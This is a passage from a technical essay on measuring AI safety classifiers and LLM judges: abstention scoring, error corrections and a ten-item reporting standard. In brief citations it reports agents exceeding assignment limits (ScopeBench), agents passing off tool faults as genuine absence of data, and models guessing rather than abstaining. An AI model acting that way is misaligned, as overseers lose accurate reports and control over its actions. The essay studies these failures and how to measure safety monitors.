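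Expected cost requires somebody to choose λ, and people will disagree about the choice. F1 doesn't remove that disagreement. With expected cost, an evaluator can at least calculate the cost for several values of λ, as Hu did, and see whether the ranking changes.

### What each treatment of abstention rewards

Now suppose the classifier can abstain. It has five posts to label, and its most probable labels for them have a 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 chance of being right. It can label any number of them, starting with the one it is surest of. In the last column, a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and a wrong answer loses three.

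| Posts answered | Accuracy on answered posts | Accuracy with abstentions as errors | Total points at +1, 0, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 20% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 97% | 39% | 1.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 57% | 2.36 |
| 4 | 89% | 71% | 2.16 |
| 5 | 83% | 83% | 1.56 |

When selective accuracy is reported without coverage, a classifier scores best by answering only the post it is most confident about. Accuracy on answered posts is an average of the classifier's confidence on them, so adding any post with below-average confidence lowers the score.

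If abstentions count as errors, an answer with confidence c earns c points on average and an abstention earns nothing. Any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining, so the classifier should always guess. If the evaluator instead counts abstentions as correct, each one earns a full point and the classifier should answer only when it is certain.

The points in the last column belong to a family of scores with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

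c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A penalty of three corresponds to t = 0.75, so the classifier should answer the first three posts and leave the last two. An evaluator can set t anywhere. At t = 0 the penalty vanishes and guessing always pays, and as t approaches 1 the penalty grows without limit.

When a guard has only two verdicts to choose from, its confidence in the more probable one is always at least 50%. A one-point penalty for errors (t = 0.5) would therefore never reward the guard for abstaining. An evaluator who wants a two-way guard to pass doubtful cases to moderators needs a larger penalty.

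### Chow's rule

Engineers derived this threshold long before language models existed, for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model of abstention to Chow's paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The model assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and d to an abstention. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − c, so the classifier should abstain if c is less than 1 − d. This is the same rule as before, with t = 1 − d. If the penalty for sending a case to a moderator is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the guard should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

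Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Cases that are only just rejected at threshold d have an error probability of d. If tightening the threshold slightly near d = 0.1 sends another 100 cases to moderators, it prevents about ten errors. An operator could in principle estimate the guard's error rate this way without reference labels, but only if the guard's probabilities are correct.

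Safety work needs a version with unequal penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. Clearing then has the lowest expected penalty if the probability of harm is below 5%, flagging has the lowest above 50%, and everything in between should go to a moderator. A single confidence threshold cannot produce this pattern, because clearing an item requires 95% confidence that it is harmless, while flagging it requires only 50% confidence that it is harmful.

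Errors in the estimated probabilities are another reason to use more than one threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when these estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Telling language models the rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this reasoning to false statements by chatbots. They argue that models keep making things up partly because benchmarks reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They proposed stating t and the penalty in each question, as some school exams do. (Their example gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

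*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that paper, tried this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. It used an equivalent scale on which a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. The models abstained more often as t rose, so the instructions had some effect. But when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

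Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models and found that smaller models hardly respond to the confidence threshold t stated in the prompt. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, which left little room for an increase. But without the line, raising t lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is comparing its confidence with the stated threshold.

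Other researchers have looked for better ways to control abstention. *I-CALM* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt. By Moon's account, it found that the reward for abstaining affected models' behaviour much more than the penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty during training teaches a model only one threshold, so it trains models to follow whichever threshold the user requests, with good results. Moon's more limited attempt at such training was less successful. One model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at the more permissive 0.3, which it had not seen in training.

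Moon also tried using ordinary software to release an answer only if the model's recalibrated confidence exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and scored clearly higher than asking the model to abstain. But when Moon calibrated the confidence on one set of questions and used it on another, the method scored worse at t = 0.75 than never answering. A guard's developer could use the same method, but would face the same problem if real traffic differed from the calibration data.

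The next table lists the behaviour that gets the best expected score under each convention.

| Scoring convention | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Brier or logarithmic score | Report the true probability |
| Accuracy on all cases | Choose the most probable label |
| Expected cost | Flag if the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + λ) |
| F1 on the harmful class | Flag above half the best achievable F1, or flag everything if the classifier has learned nothing |
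| Any-match credit | Name every label |
| Accuracy on answered cases | Answer only the surest case |
| Abstentions counted as errors | Always guess |
| Abstentions counted as correct | Answer only if certain |
| +1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) | Answer if confidence exceeds t |

### Labels that are wrong or disputed

All these results assume that the reference label is the outcome. That is reasonable for weather, since it either rained or it didn't. Harm labels are annotators' judgments, so a proper scoring rule rewards a classifier for predicting what the annotators wrote, including their mistakes.

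Scores with more extreme thresholds need more accurate labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of harmful posts and 10% of benign ones. A post that has probability q of being harmful will then be labelled harmful with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. If the evaluator also treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best strategy is to flag every post whose probability of a "harmful" label exceeds 10%. Every post with any chance of being harmful meets that condition, so the score rewards flagging practically everything. The abstention score at t = 0.9 fails in the opposite direction, because even a guard that classified every post correctly would match the label only 90% of the time and so would gain nothing by answering.

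Proper rules work better when annotators honestly disagree. If two of five annotators read the comment about the referee as a threat, an evaluator can score the classifier against each annotator's label and average the results. The average Brier penalty is lowest when the classifier reports 0.4, the share of annotators who saw a threat. The squared error that Guerdan and colleagues use for response sets works on the same principle. But the reported probability now means the share of people who see a threat, and a platform still has to decide how large that share must be before it acts.

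### Classifiers without probabilities

Many guards return only a verdict. If an evaluator treats "unsafe" as a probability of 1 and "safe" as 0, the Brier score equals the error rate and adds no information.

The evaluator can do better by assigning a probability of harm to each kind of output, based on how often conversations with that output were harmful in a separate labelled sample. Suppose that sample has the same proportions as the thousand conversations, where about 55% of flagged conversations, 1% of cleared ones and 40% of those without a verdict were harmful. With these probabilities, the guard's Brier score is 0.056. If its flags instead count as certain and its missing verdicts count as cleared, the score is 0.091, slightly worse than the 0.090 from giving every conversation a 10% probability of harm. The guard's outputs are informative, but a flagged conversation is only about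 as likely to be harmful as not. The probabilities would need updating for traffic with a different prevalence of harm.

Even when a model supplies a number, that number may not be a usable probability. Moon asked one model whether each of its own answers was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. With a threshold of 0.75 on this raw confidence, the model scored −0.89 per question, while never answering would have scored zero. Recalibrating on 100 labelled questions raised the score to −0.04, and recalibrating on 200 raised it to +0.02. Labelling 200 examples is little work for a developer who wants a guard to abstain sensibly.

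### Incentives for a classifier that cannot respond

Choosing a different score doesn't change how a finished classifier behaves, so a scoring rule for it could be seen as only a way to describe its errors, with no role as an incentive. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used a penalty this way to test commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer. The products received no information about the penalty, so the score measured how they behave as sold.

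The penalty still matters for such a product, because it determines which product ranks highest. Suppose classifier A answers all 100 cases and gets 90 right, while B answers 80 and gets 76 right. A earns 90 points minus ten penalties, and B earns 76 points minus four. A scores higher if t is below 0.7, and B scores higher if t is above it. Neither is better in general, so an evaluator who publishes one ranking has chosen a threshold, even if nobody discussed it, and ranking by plain accuracy sets that threshold at zero.

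Developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and the version they release, so a classifier can end up guessing without having seen the scoring rule. The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how this could happen. They tested a simple safeguard that asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Without any scoring instructions in the prompt, the safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5. When a scoring rule deducted one point for each error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. A team that selected by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for every model.

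## How do inflated scores mislead people who rely on the classifier?

An operator can use a guard's reported scores to estimate how much harm the guard will miss and how common harm is on the service. A developer can use them to choose between guards or to decide whether a new chatbot is safe enough to release. An inflated score can badly distort some of these judgments and barely affect others.

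### How much harm gets through

The amount of undetected harm follows directly from recall:

missed harm = harmful cases × (1 − recall)

The guard in the thousand-conversation example has a recall of 0.85 if the evaluator drops missing verdicts and 0.51 if the evaluator counts them as cleared. Someone relying on the 0.85 figure would expect the guard to leave 150 of every 1,000 harmful conversations unflagged. It leaves 490 unflagged, wrongly clearing 90 and giving no verdict on 400. A service that lets conversations through without a verdict would therefore let through more than three times as many harmful conversations as expected. A service that blocks conversations without a verdict would let through only the 90, so the 0.85 figure slightly understates the share of harmful conversations it stops.

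The gap widens proportionally if an operator runs two guards in a row. If each has a recall of 0.85 and their errors are independent, about 23 of every 1,000 harmful conversations get past both. If each has a recall of 0.51, about 240 do. Two guards will often miss the same subtle conversations, so both figures are probably too low.

Operators seldom see the harmful conversations a guard misses, because moderators mostly review what it has flagged. Suppose moderators confirm that 510 of the flagged conversations are harmful. An operator who believes recall is 0.85 divides 510 by 0.85 and concludes there were 600 harmful conversations, of which the guard missed 90. If recall is really 0.51, there were 1,000 harmful conversations, and the guard missed 490.

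Lawmakers in the European Union have used the same arithmetic in their debate about scanning messages for child sexual abuse. *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, by the children's rights organisation CRIN, describes a scenario in which 10,000 of a billion daily messages contain abuse material. A classifier with a recall of 80% would miss 2,000 of them a day. The 80% figure apparently comes from tests by the classifier's developer, Thorn. For each percentage point by which it overstates recall, another 100 messages a day would go undetected.

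### Estimating how common harm is

The share of conversations that a guard flags is a poor estimate of prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this equation for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

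The correction works only if missing verdicts are handled the same way in the flag rate, recall and specificity. The table shows the correction applied to the thousand conversations, 10% of which are harmful.

| Missing verdicts in recall and specificity | Recall | Specificity | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.85 | 0.950 | 9.3% of all conversations | 5.4% |
| Dropped | 0.85 | 0.950 | 10.3% of answered conversations | 6.7% |
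| Counted as cleared | 0.51 | 0.953 | 9.3% of all conversations | 10.0% |
| Counted as flagged | 0.91 | 0.887 | 19.3% of all conversations | 10.0% |

The 5.4% estimate is wrong because it mixes two conventions. The 6.7% estimate is correct for the 900 conversations with a verdict, 60 of which are harmful, but it leaves out the conversations without a verdict, where harm is most concentrated.

The raw flag rate of 9.3% is closer to the truth than either of these because the guard's 49 misses and 42 false alarms nearly cancel out. They would not cancel if harm became rarer. If it fell to 2% of conversations and the guard handled harmful and benign ones as before, the guard would flag 5.6%, almost three times the true prevalence. The correction would give 2% if the operator counted missing verdicts as cleared throughout. It would give only 0.7% if the operator combined the overall flag rate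 with the recall and specificity from the answered cases. This second calculation would give a negative estimate whenever true prevalence was below about 0.7%, and the operator might conclude that there was no harm at all.

When harm is rare, a tiny error in specificity can matter more than a large error in recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a sample of content and estimate the daily share of views that go to content breaking its policies. If 0.1% of views are violations, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views, the estimate is about 90% too high. The missed violations alone would make it only 10% too low.

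Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or once the model's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating the model's error rates on samples drawn the same way as the main sample, because a convenient test set may misrepresent the content people see most.

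### Correcting the verdicts of language-model judges

AI developers have the same problem when they use a language model to judge what share of a chatbot's answers are harmful or correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose having people label a small calibration set, measuring the judge's recall and specificity on it, and then applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's verdicts on a much larger test set. Their confidence interval allows for chance variation in both sets. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it rests on this formula:

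variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + π² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the share of positive verdicts on n test cases, π is the corrected estimate, r is recall on m₁ positive calibration cases, and s is specificity on m₀ negative ones. When a judge is close to guessing, r + s − 1 is close to zero, so π becomes extremely uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction also assumes a judge better than random guessing.

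Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with recall 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. They tried 21 true rates between zero and 100%, running each 10,000 times. The raw share of positive verdicts was too high when the true rate was below 75% and too low when it was above. Except near a few true rates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw share almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time across all the rates tested.

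A developer could also skip the judge and estimate the rate directly from the human labels. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if a judge's recall and specificity are both 90%, using the labels to calibrate the judge gives a more precise estimate only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, and most kinds of harm are much rarer than that. If both are below about 85%, calibrating the judge is never more precise than using the labels directly.

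Prediction-powered inference measures the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on the calibration set, then adjusts the flag rate on the large set by that amount. A tuned version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations.

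Their formulas apply to the guard. Suppose people label a random sample of 1,000 conversations with the same proportions as the example, the operator counts missing verdicts as cleared, and unlabelled traffic is practically unlimited.

| Use of the 1,000 labels | 95% margin of error around 10% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.4 points |
| Direct count of harmful labels | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 points |

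Unlike basic prediction-powered inference, the Rogan–Gladen correction can still use old labels when prevalence changes. In the labelled sample, the guard flags 9.3% of conversations and people label 10% as harmful, so basic prediction-powered inference adds 0.7 points to the flag rate. If harm fell to 2%, the flag rate would fall to 5.6%, and adding the same 0.7 points would give an estimate of 6.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%, as long as the guard's recall and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated calibration and test sets with different mixes. An operator with a fresh random sample should therefore prefer PPI++, while one with older labels may be better off with Rogan–Gladen.

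Neither method can make up for a judge that catches very few defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and had a recall of about 0.2. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true figure is between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact recall and specificity. Someone who believed its recall was 0.85 would estimate 12% or less. The range is rough because the study measured recall per type of defect, while the correction needs it per turn of conversation. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and the Rogan–Gladen correction could not show how many defects the judge had missed.

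Other researchers use the correction more cautiously. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, and its judge flags too many violations. Its main results are the rate of mechanically verifiable violations, which is a lower bound, and an uncorrected total that adds the judge's verdicts. It uses the corrected total only as a sensitivity check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies error rates estimated from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

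### When the order changes

A scoring convention has a level effect if it raises scores, and a ranking effect if it changes their order. Level effects matter most when a decision depends on a fixed standard. If a company requires a recall of at least 0.80 before release, the guard passes with its lenient score of 0.85 but fails with its strict score of 0.51, even if lenient scoring raises every other classifier's score by the same amount.

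Dropping missing verdicts instead of counting them as errors divides a guard's accuracy by its coverage, the share of items on which it gave a verdict. This can change the ranking of guards, but only if their coverage differs. It changed the ranking of the AI agents tested on InjecAgent. Other scoring choices changed the ranking in the 2023 value-detection competition and when Guerdan and colleagues selected judges by their agreement with forced-choice labels.

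The same distinction applies when a developer uses a judge to compare two chatbots. If the judge has the same recall and specificity on both chatbots' answers, then on average

difference in positive verdicts = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

When a developer compares two chatbots using a judge that is imperfect but better than chance, and equally accurate on both chatbots' answers, the gap between their scores will look smaller but won't reverse, apart from chance variation. If the developer corrects both scores with the same inflated recall, the size of the gap will be wrong but the order will still be right. If the judge is more accurate on one chatbot's answers than on the other's, the order may be wrong too.

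In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions in MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark. The judge's recall plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
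|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong answer worse, because the formula divides any mismatch by a small number. PPI++ identified the right winner but greatly exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model before comparing them, but this check can miss problems. It found no problem on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points.

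Correction can also restore a ranking. Lee and colleagues used judges to rank six chatbots and compared the results with people's preferences over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw verdicts never reproduced the human ranking, while corrected ones did so in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, correction reduced the matches from 86 to 46 because the small calibration set added noise. With four times as many calibration labels, correction increased GPT-4.1's matches from 61 to 75.

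### Accuracy figures in European policy

Clear cases of a regulator misled by a lenient scoring convention are hard to find. The closest comes from the EU's debate about message scanning. A European Commission infographic (2023) gives the accuracy of existing technologies as up to 99.9%. According to CRIN, the Commission's impact assessment reported 99.9% precision for Thorn's classifier at 80% recall. If the infographic refers to that result, its "accuracy" figure omits that the classifier missed a fifth of the abuse material.

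The 99.9% might not hold on real traffic either. In the scenario with a billion messages, wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would produce a million false alarms a day. With only 8,000 correct flags, fewer than 1% of flags would be right. The Parliament's assessment estimated that checking them would take about 800 people. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), concluded that tools for detecting new abuse material and grooming are much less accurate than tools for recognising known material.

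The Commission also cited 88% accuracy for Microsoft's grooming detector. Microsoft advises against relying on that figure in EU policy discussions because it describes a single English-language technique trained on a small dataset.

A later report, the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), reviews a temporary law that allows messaging services to scan for abuse. It lists error rates that the companies calculated in different ways. These are the figures for 2024:

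| Company | Error rate | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | A human reviewer rejects a flagged item |
| Meta | 0.12% | Meta restores an item or reverses an action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | LinkedIn reverses a restriction after an appeal (0 of 0) |
| Yubo | 13% | Moderators take no action on a flagged case |

Users appealed about 5% of Meta's 1.5 million actions, and Meta's reported error rate in effect counts nearly all the rest as correct without a check. Meta reversed 2.3% of the appealed actions. People with innocent content have more reason to appeal but may not bother, so the true error rate could lie between Meta's reported rate and 2.3%. Yubo's much higher rate of 13% is not directly comparable, because it comes from human review and covers only new material and grooming, which are harder to detect than the known images behind Google's figure. None of these rates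 measures how much abuse the tools missed.

The Commission acknowledges that the methods differ and that the data are insufficient to determine whether the law proportionately balances protecting children with users' privacy. It still found no indication that the law was disproportionate, citing the thousands of children identified and the millions of images and videos removed. The error rates were only part of its case, and nothing in the report shows that measuring them more strictly would have changed its conclusion.

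## What should a report of classifier accuracy contain?

Many researchers give less detail than the companies that reported to the European Commission, which at least stated what they had counted as an error. Opitz examined how organisers explained their choice of metric in 42 overview papers from SemEval, the yearly series of language-processing competitions that included the 2023 value-detection contest. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula. A sensible argument for the metric appeared in 10.9% (probably a misprint for 11.9%, or five papers) and a weak one in 14.3%. The other 73.8% offered no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard".

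The choice of metric should depend on how serious a mistake on each class is, not only on whether the classes are imbalanced. Papers often cite imbalance alone. For example, *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a safety model from Alibaba, gives it as the reason for using macro F1.

### What guard developers and testers publish

GuardBench, a leaderboard from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ranks 15 guard models by their mean F1 on six collections of texts. It doesn't report recall, specificity or the share of texts that are harmful. The researchers chose F1 over the area under the precision-recall curve because they found that the latter overemphasised precision and hid important details. But F1 alone also doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms.

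GuardBench publishes all six scores, so readers can see how much averaging them affects a guard's rank. Four of the collections contain German, French, Italian or Spanish prompts. The guard MD-Judge, which does much worse outside English, ranks 11th overall but would rank fifth on the two English collections. By contrast, IBM Research's post *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports "scores of 86% and 85%" for the company's best guards without saying that they are F1 scores, and many people would take them for the share of correct answers.

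Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also leads with average F1 but adds recall and specificity. The testing firm partnered with Nvidia, which makes some of the guards it tested, and says it did the analysis independently. It ran every guard on the same 7,232 prompts and published the instructions it used.

An F1 score averaged across datasets combines scores with very different baselines. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, so a classifier that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.13. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, the same classifier gets 0.62.

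Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, often leave readers to work out the errors. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71 on the MM-SafetyBench benchmark. These figures fit a test set that contains only harmful prompts. With no harmless prompts to flag wrongly, precision is 1, recall equals accuracy, and F1 is 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or 0.71. If so, the model missed 45% of the harmful prompts, and a program that flagged everything would have had an accuracy of 1.00.

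The same card reports both accuracy and F1 as 0.85 on XSTest prompts. If Nvidia used the standard 450 prompts, these rounded figures imply that the guard wrongly flagged between 17% and 28% of the safe ones. The card lists false positive rates between 0.1% and 6%, but Nvidia measured them on exam questions, documents and diagrams that it assumed were all safe. Those rates are weak evidence of how the guard treats harmless requests that contain alarming words.

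More exact figures let a reader work out the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% and an F1 of 95.26% on XSTest for its guard, LR-Guard. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so the guard wrongly flagged 10 of them. Given those 10 false alarms, the F1 is possible only if the guard correctly flagged 191 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Few readers will do this arithmetic, and they wouldn't need to if developers reported the four counts.

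*RePolicy* describes its tests in unusual detail. It lists the number of safe and unsafe records in each of its six benchmarks, prints its formulas, and checks that every model has a verdict on all 7,369 records. But it reports results only as F1 on the unsafe class. The published counts imply that flagging every record as unsafe would average 79.8 out of 100. The paper's own guard averages 88.2, but 16 of the 19 outside models it is compared with score below 79.8. On one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, flagging every record would score 79.1, more than any model in the paper, including RePolicy's guard at 62.8.

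The table compares these sources with another model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*. None of the five gives confidence intervals beside its main scores.

| Source | Scores | Share of unsafe cases | Unreadable outputs | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | F1 | Not given | Not mentioned | Not stated, but the figures fit a plain mean |
| Artificial Analysis | F1, recall, specificity | Given for two of three datasets | Not mentioned | Plain mean |
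| NVIDIA | Accuracy, F1, some false positive rates | Given only for the three all-safe sets | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| IBM Research | F1 for safety, balanced accuracy for other tasks | Not given | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| *RePolicy* | F1 | Given for all six benchmarks | Requires a verdict on every record | Formula for a plain mean |

### Missing verdicts in the software

Even when a report gives a verdict for every case, the software may have filled in verdicts that the classifier never gave. *RePolicy* describes how it read each guard's output. For one guard, AgentDoG, it counts an output as unsafe if the first line begins with "unsafe" and as safe otherwise. A garbled answer would therefore be counted as safe, and readers can tell only because the paper states the rule.

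*Safety for Whom?* (2026) had a similar problem. It used WildGuard to judge whether a chatbot had refused a request, and its software counted any unreadable judgment as "not a refusal". This makes the chatbot look better on harmless requests, where refusals are errors, and worse on harmful ones, where refusals are correct. The paper acknowledges that nobody can now count these cases because the software did not log them.

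Parse failures are easy to log. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Nemotron Content Safety* describes software that runs one of Nvidia's guard models. If the software cannot parse the guard's verdict, it treats the text as unsafe and records a parse failure, so an operator can block the text and still count the failure separately.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) shows how to report cases that an evaluator has to exclude. It tested what AI agents do when a tool returns empty or malformed data. It excluded 84 of 480 runs, 66 because the agent hit a step limit and 18 because of invalid tool calls. It then tested whether the exclusions were spread evenly and found that they were not. The malformed-data condition accounted for 37 of the 84, and OpenAI's models had none.

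In 56.6% of the remaining runs, the agent presented the fault as a genuine absence of data. From the published counts, a reader can calculate that the rate for all 480 runs is between 47% and 64%.

### A reporting standard

A report of a classifier's accuracy should contain ten things.

1. The number of cases for every combination of reference label and verdict, including missing verdicts. Readers can calculate any of the usual metrics from the counts, but they often can't recover the counts from a metric.
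2. Coverage for harmful and benign cases separately, with the lowest and highest scores that the missing verdicts allow. Overall coverage can look good even if the guard often gives no verdict on harmful cases.
3. Recall and specificity for each test set, or recall for every class if there are more than two. An average can hide a class that the classifier never finds.
4. The prevalence of harm in the test set and the prevalence expected in use. Accuracy, precision and F1 all change with it.
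5. How the developer chose the decision threshold, and on which data. If the developer chose it on the test set, some of the score is luck.
6. The exact formula, including how it averages classes and treats classes that do not occur. The name "macro F1" covers two different calculations.
7. The scores of a program that flags everything, one that clears everything and one that guesses at random. An F1 of 0.70 is good on some test sets and worthless on others.
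8. Strict and lenient scores side by side, wherever the evaluator gives credit for partial matches, accepts several labels or drops cases.
9. Confidence intervals. LR-Guard's false positive rate of 4%, for example, rests on ten errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7%.
10. The scoring code and the classifier's output for each case, so that other people can check the score or calculate a different one.

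If a guard outputs probabilities, the report should also score them with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, because counts of verdicts don't measure how accurate those probabilities are.

If the test covers a whole chatbot, the report should count the prompts the guard blocked separately from those the model refused. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) did this for a guard that read different inputs in different setups. In one setup, the guard blocked 28 prompts and the model refused another 34 that the guard had let through. In another, the guard blocked 98 and the model refused one. Counting all refusals together would have credited the guard with 62 blocks in the first setup, more than twice the actual 28.

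Recall and specificity belong in the report even if the evaluator prefers another headline, because they carry over to new data better than precision does. Opitz shows how to estimate precision on unlabelled traffic:

precision in use ≈ recall × expected prevalence / share of traffic flagged

An operator can measure the share of conversations a guard flags by running it. If a guard with a recall of 0.51 flags 5% of conversations and the operator expects 1% to be harmful, about 10% of the flags will be right. This estimate assumes that the guard's recall is the same on the operator's traffic as on the test set, which may not be true. *TRACE* found that ShieldGemma models flagged safe content much more readily than they missed unsafe content. In tests by Harsh and colleagues, the smallest ShieldGemma model missed unsafe content more readily than it flagged safe content. Recall and specificity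 from a single test set can therefore mislead, so a report should give both for each test set.

Several of the ten items have been standard in medicine for years. STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, covers the cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, how researchers handled indeterminate and missing results, and whether they fixed the cut-off in advance. Reports on guard and value classifiers also need an item on averaging over many classes, which STARD lacks.

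Metrics Reloaded, a framework that Lena Maier-Hein, Annika Reinke and colleagues published in 2024, helps researchers choose metrics for image analysis. Researchers first describe their problem in a "fingerprint", which covers properties such as class imbalance, whether some errors are worse than others, and whether the test set has the same prevalence as the intended setting. The framework then guides them to suitable metrics. The developer of a guard could write a similar description, stating who will act on the verdicts, what happens to cases that don't get a verdict, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

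### The thousand conversations, reported in full

The next table applies the standard to the guard from the earlier example. We assume that the chatbot lets conversations through when the guard gives no verdict, and that the operator expects 1% of real conversations to be harmful.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 100 harmful conversations | 51 flagged, 9 cleared, 40 without a verdict |
| 900 benign conversations | 42 flagged, 798 cleared, 60 without a verdict |
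| Coverage | 90% (60% of harmful conversations, 93% of benign ones) |
| Recall | 51% (95% interval 41% to 61%) |
| Recall allowed by the missing verdicts | 51% to 91% |
| Specificity | 95.3% (95% interval 93.8% to 96.5%) |
| Specificity allowed by the missing verdicts | 88.7% to 95.3% |
| Prevalence of harm | 10% in the test, 1% expected in use |
| Precision | 55% in the test, about 10% expected in use |
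| Decision threshold | None, because the guard returns only verdicts |
| Formula for F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for the harmful class, with missing verdicts counted as cleared |
| F1 | 0.53, or 0.67 if missing verdicts are dropped |
| F1 of simple baselines | Flag everything 0.18, flag 9.3% at random 0.10, clear everything 0 |
| Code and outputs | Scoring script and a file with all 1,000 verdicts |

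The two ranges for recall measure different kinds of uncertainty. The range from 41% to 61% comes from having only 100 harmful conversations, so a larger test would narrow it. The range from 51% to 91% comes from the missing verdicts. To narrow it, the developer has to find out why the guard gives no verdict and fix the cause, because a larger test would leave the range just as wide.

Without such a table, a developer could publish any of the following figures as the guard's F1.

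| Missing verdicts | F1 on the harmful class | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as cleared | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Counted as flagged | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Dropped | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

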